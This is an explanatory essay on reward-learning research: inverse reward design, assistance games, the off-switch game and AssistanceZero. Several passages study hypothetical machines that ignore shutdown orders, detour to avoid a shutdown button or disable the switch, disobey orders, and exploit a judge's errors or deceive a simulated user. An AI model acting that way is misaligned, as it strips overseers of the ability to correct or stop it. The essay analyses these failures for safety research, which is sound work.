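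Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each possible proxy has its own planning problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2018 follow-up, points out that the method also assumes we know which proxies the designer could have chosen and how a machine would act on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a shortcut: the robot acts as if it had seen β demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour in the designer's environment, and runs ordinary IRL on them.

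### Planning for the worst plausible reward

To act on the result, a cautious robot samples several reward functions w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior. It then chooses the route ξ whose worst score is highest:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the route. This rule has a flaw, which shows up in a single choice between a path and a railway.

| Possible reward | Path | Railway |
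|---|---|---|
| Railway is a short cut | 1 | 2 |
| Railway is deadly | 1 | −1,000 |
| Railway is deadly, with 2,000 added to both options | 2,001 | 1,000 |

With the first two rewards, the worst scores are 1 for the path and −1,000 for the railway, so the robot takes the path. The third reward represents the same preference as the second. But if it replaces the second, the worst scores become 1 for the path and 2 for the railway, so the robot crosses the railway.

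The planner therefore needs a reference point that has the same value under every reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this as comparing each state with some baseline features. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by using the average outcome in the designer's environment, and also by taking the worst case separately at each step. If a route crosses two unfamiliar kinds of ground, taking the worst case at each step works as long as each kind is penalised by at least one sampled reward, whereas taking it over the whole route may need a single sampled reward that penalises both.

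"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the area in the test maps. In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In the harder ones, it had only 50 noisy measurements of each square, and the designer had fitted the proxy reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets. Robots that used inverse reward design and cautious planning entered the lava much less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the cautious robots because the labels made it harder to infer the reward and estimate its uncertainty.

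Another test used two sensors whose readings agreed in the designer's environment. In the test maps, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The proxy gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot tended to go to a target that both sensors identified as one.

These are small simulations with an invented designer. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that designers' mistakes are random, and it doesn't correct a systematic mistake about situations they did consider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

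### Assistance games

A machine has a reason to ask questions if its goal is to satisfy a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a prior over it. If the machine learns from its owner's behaviour that coffee is good in the morning, it should bring the owner coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

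The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. Suppose a person values paperclips at 0.49 each and staples at 0.51. They can make two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would interpret this as a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

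People who know that a machine is learning from them may therefore behave differently from people who don't, and a model that leaves this out is misspecified. The difference can help the machine learn. In simulated navigation tasks, robots learned better from demonstrations designed to teach them than from demonstrations that earned the most reward, even though their IRL algorithm assumed that the demonstrator was maximizing reward.

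### What a veto is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the same idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows what the action is worth and allows it only if it does more good than harm.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.999 and −500 with probability 0.001.

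| Option | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without permission | 1 | −500 | 0.499 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Letting the person decide is worth 0.5 more than acting. If U is the value of the action, the general formula for the gain over the robot's next best option is

min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

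The first term, the gain over switching off, is 0.999 here, and the second, the gain over acting, is 0.5. The robot maximises average reward and would accept a veto because the veto contains information, so it needs no built-in caution. It would give up as much as 0.5 in reward to ask first, although it is 99.9% sure that the action is good.

The person doesn't have to be perfect for asking to be worthwhile. Someone who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 would approve the good action 73% of the time and almost never approve the bad one, so asking would be worth 0.73. But if the person decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 0.25, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

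Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In the same paper's simulations, exaggerated uncertainty made the robot more willing to ask but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

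### When the true reward is missing

Now suppose the robot's prior leaves out the bad case. The robot then estimates that the action is certainly worth 1 and that asking gains nothing. If taking up the person's time subtracts even 0.01 from the reward, the robot acts every time without asking. Its real average reward is 0.499, when it could have had 0.989 by asking. Underestimating the danger is almost as harmful. If the robot gives the bad case a probability of one in a million, it estimates that asking gains only 0.0005, which is less than the 0.01 subtracted, so it still doesn't ask.

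The main objection to relying on uncertainty for safety is that the protection depends on the true reward being among the possibilities, with enough probability to matter, and on the robot correctly understanding what people tell it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make the same assumptions in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They prove that a robot with the right prior and behavioural model does at least as well on average by acting on its own estimate of what a person wants as by following every order, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

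They then simulated robots with the wrong model. In each round, a person who made random mistakes ordered one of ten actions, and the robot either obeyed or chose another. Robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, so the person could be better off with a robot that followed every order.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a machine ignores an order to shut down. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. In 10% of machines, a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine values the action at either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain, but both possibilities favour acting, so no order can change its decision. In 5% of all cases, a faulty machine takes a harmful action and the person loses 50. This adds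 an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs any gains from the other cases, since those are at most 2.

Testing would probably reveal Carey's error, because the faulty machine does the wrong thing half the time. A prior that leaves out a rare danger is harder to detect, since the machine behaves correctly until the danger appears.

### Broader priors and a separate off switch

One reply is to give the machine a broader prior. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models obeyed more often than robots with the correct model, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. The prior doesn't need to be right about whether something is good or bad. For example, if a robot assigns equal probability to crossing a railway being worth +1,000 or −1,000, its expected gain from asking is 500.

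But someone has to include the relevant feature, and Carey argues that no machine can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. Real systems need approximations, which could leave out the same dangers. The harder Lavaland tests suggest a partial answer, because the robot became cautious about lava from raw measurements, although nothing labelled it as lava. Even in those tests, the set of possible rewards has to include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot saw only the colours of the squares, a weighted sum of colour values probably couldn't express the right reward.

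Experience can correct a poor prior about ordinary mistakes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that plays the same game many times and sees the reward after each round. If an action is catastrophic, seeing the reward afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

Another reply is to make shutdown independent of the learned reward. In Carey's example, a machine that its programmers force to obey shutdown orders is safe as long as it can't avoid receiving them. If it can, the faulty machine takes a detour to avoid the shutdown button, because people occasionally press it by mistake. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, even a sound machine shuts down and does no useful work. If the reward exactly matches what the machine expects to lose by shutting down, a tiny benefit from the detour still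 makes it avoid the button.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly adds a shutdown command to the assistance game and treats it as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the machine's task. A separate judge of catastrophes would also help, but only if it could recognise dangers missing from the prior.

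### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A machine might also notice that its model is wrong. The posterior won't show this, because its probabilities add up to one however badly the hypotheses fit. Suppose a machine starts with even odds on two hypotheses about a courier. The first gives each of the courier's actions a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the second gives each a probability of 1 in 10,000. After three actions, the machine is 99.9% sure of the first hypothesis, even though that hypothesis gave the three actions together a probability of one in a billion.

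The robot therefore has to check how well its best hypothesis predicts what it sees. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it observed actions that were very unlikely under every hypothesis. This resembles the safe fallback that Freedman and colleagues recommend after an impossible choice. Kim and colleagues' sets of compatible rewards need a similar check.

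Milli and colleagues tested one such check. If a robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate and has the right features, it should agree with almost any first order a person gives. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders and calculated the share it would have agreed with if each had come first. If that share was too low, it kept obeying every order. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

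The check can detect only errors that affect the orders it examines. If none of the ten orders involves a railway, a model that leaves out railways passes. Carey describes a worse case, in which the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but when the robot starts to act on its own, it always chooses the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently while its model appeared to fit.

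### Choosing what to ask

A machine should choose its questions carefully, because people can answer only so many. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people rarely attend to everything when they demonstrate a task. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the coffee well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people.

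Their method first divides the features into those that the person taught well, those taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. It uses patterns in the demonstrations to find the poorly taught features and a language model to identify irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the weights of the third are close to zero. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. It chooses the pair with the highest information gain:

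H(w) − E[ H(w | answer) ]

where H(w) is the entropy of its beliefs about the weights, and the second term is the entropy it expects to remain after the answer. Because most of the uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, most of the questions are too. The robot can also tell the person which features to concentrate on.

In two simulated scenes, the method earned 13.0% more reward on average than standard preference learning after five questions, and 30.8% more in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had taught poorly, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find them itself. Explanations can also be too narrow. In simulations with only one poorly taught feature, they helped at first, but the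 results later declined because the answers didn't cover how to balance that feature against the others.

Information gain doesn't measure how costly an error would be. Suppose a robot can ask one of two questions:

| Question | Robot's beliefs | Information gain | Average benefit of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lawn better than the path? | Equally likely to be better or worse by 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.05 |
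| Is the proposed action safe? | +1 with probability 0.999, −500 otherwise | 0.011 bits | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises information gain asks about the lawn, although the other question is worth ten times as much. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead treats questions as actions in an assistance game that counts both the value of the final result and the penalty for the actions taken to reach it. This approach would favour the more valuable question, provided that the robot's prior includes the danger.

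Merker and colleagues' method also depends on the list of features. If a language model wrongly marked railways as irrelevant, the robot would have little reason to ask about them. But questions have an advantage over demonstrations for learning about rare dangers. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because carrying out arbitrary ones would be unsafe. They warn that if a robot shows people only acceptable behaviour, it can learn to overrate behaviour they would reject.

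### A test with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with few possible goals, usually about ten or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to both players' reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

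An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions before choosing what to do.

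| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the others.

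The choice of behavioural model mattered here too. One simulated person, trained to be approximately Boltzmann-rational, completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined planning with imitation of real players.

The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but it provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, and the players could undo a mistake by changing a block. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, because the usual RLHF method doesn't fit the game easily.

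They suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Training would then favour clarifying questions, and deceiving the simulated user wouldn't earn a reward unless the assistant also deceived the judge. But the judge's verdict would become the reward, so optimisation could exploit the judge's rare errors, as it does with any other learned reward.
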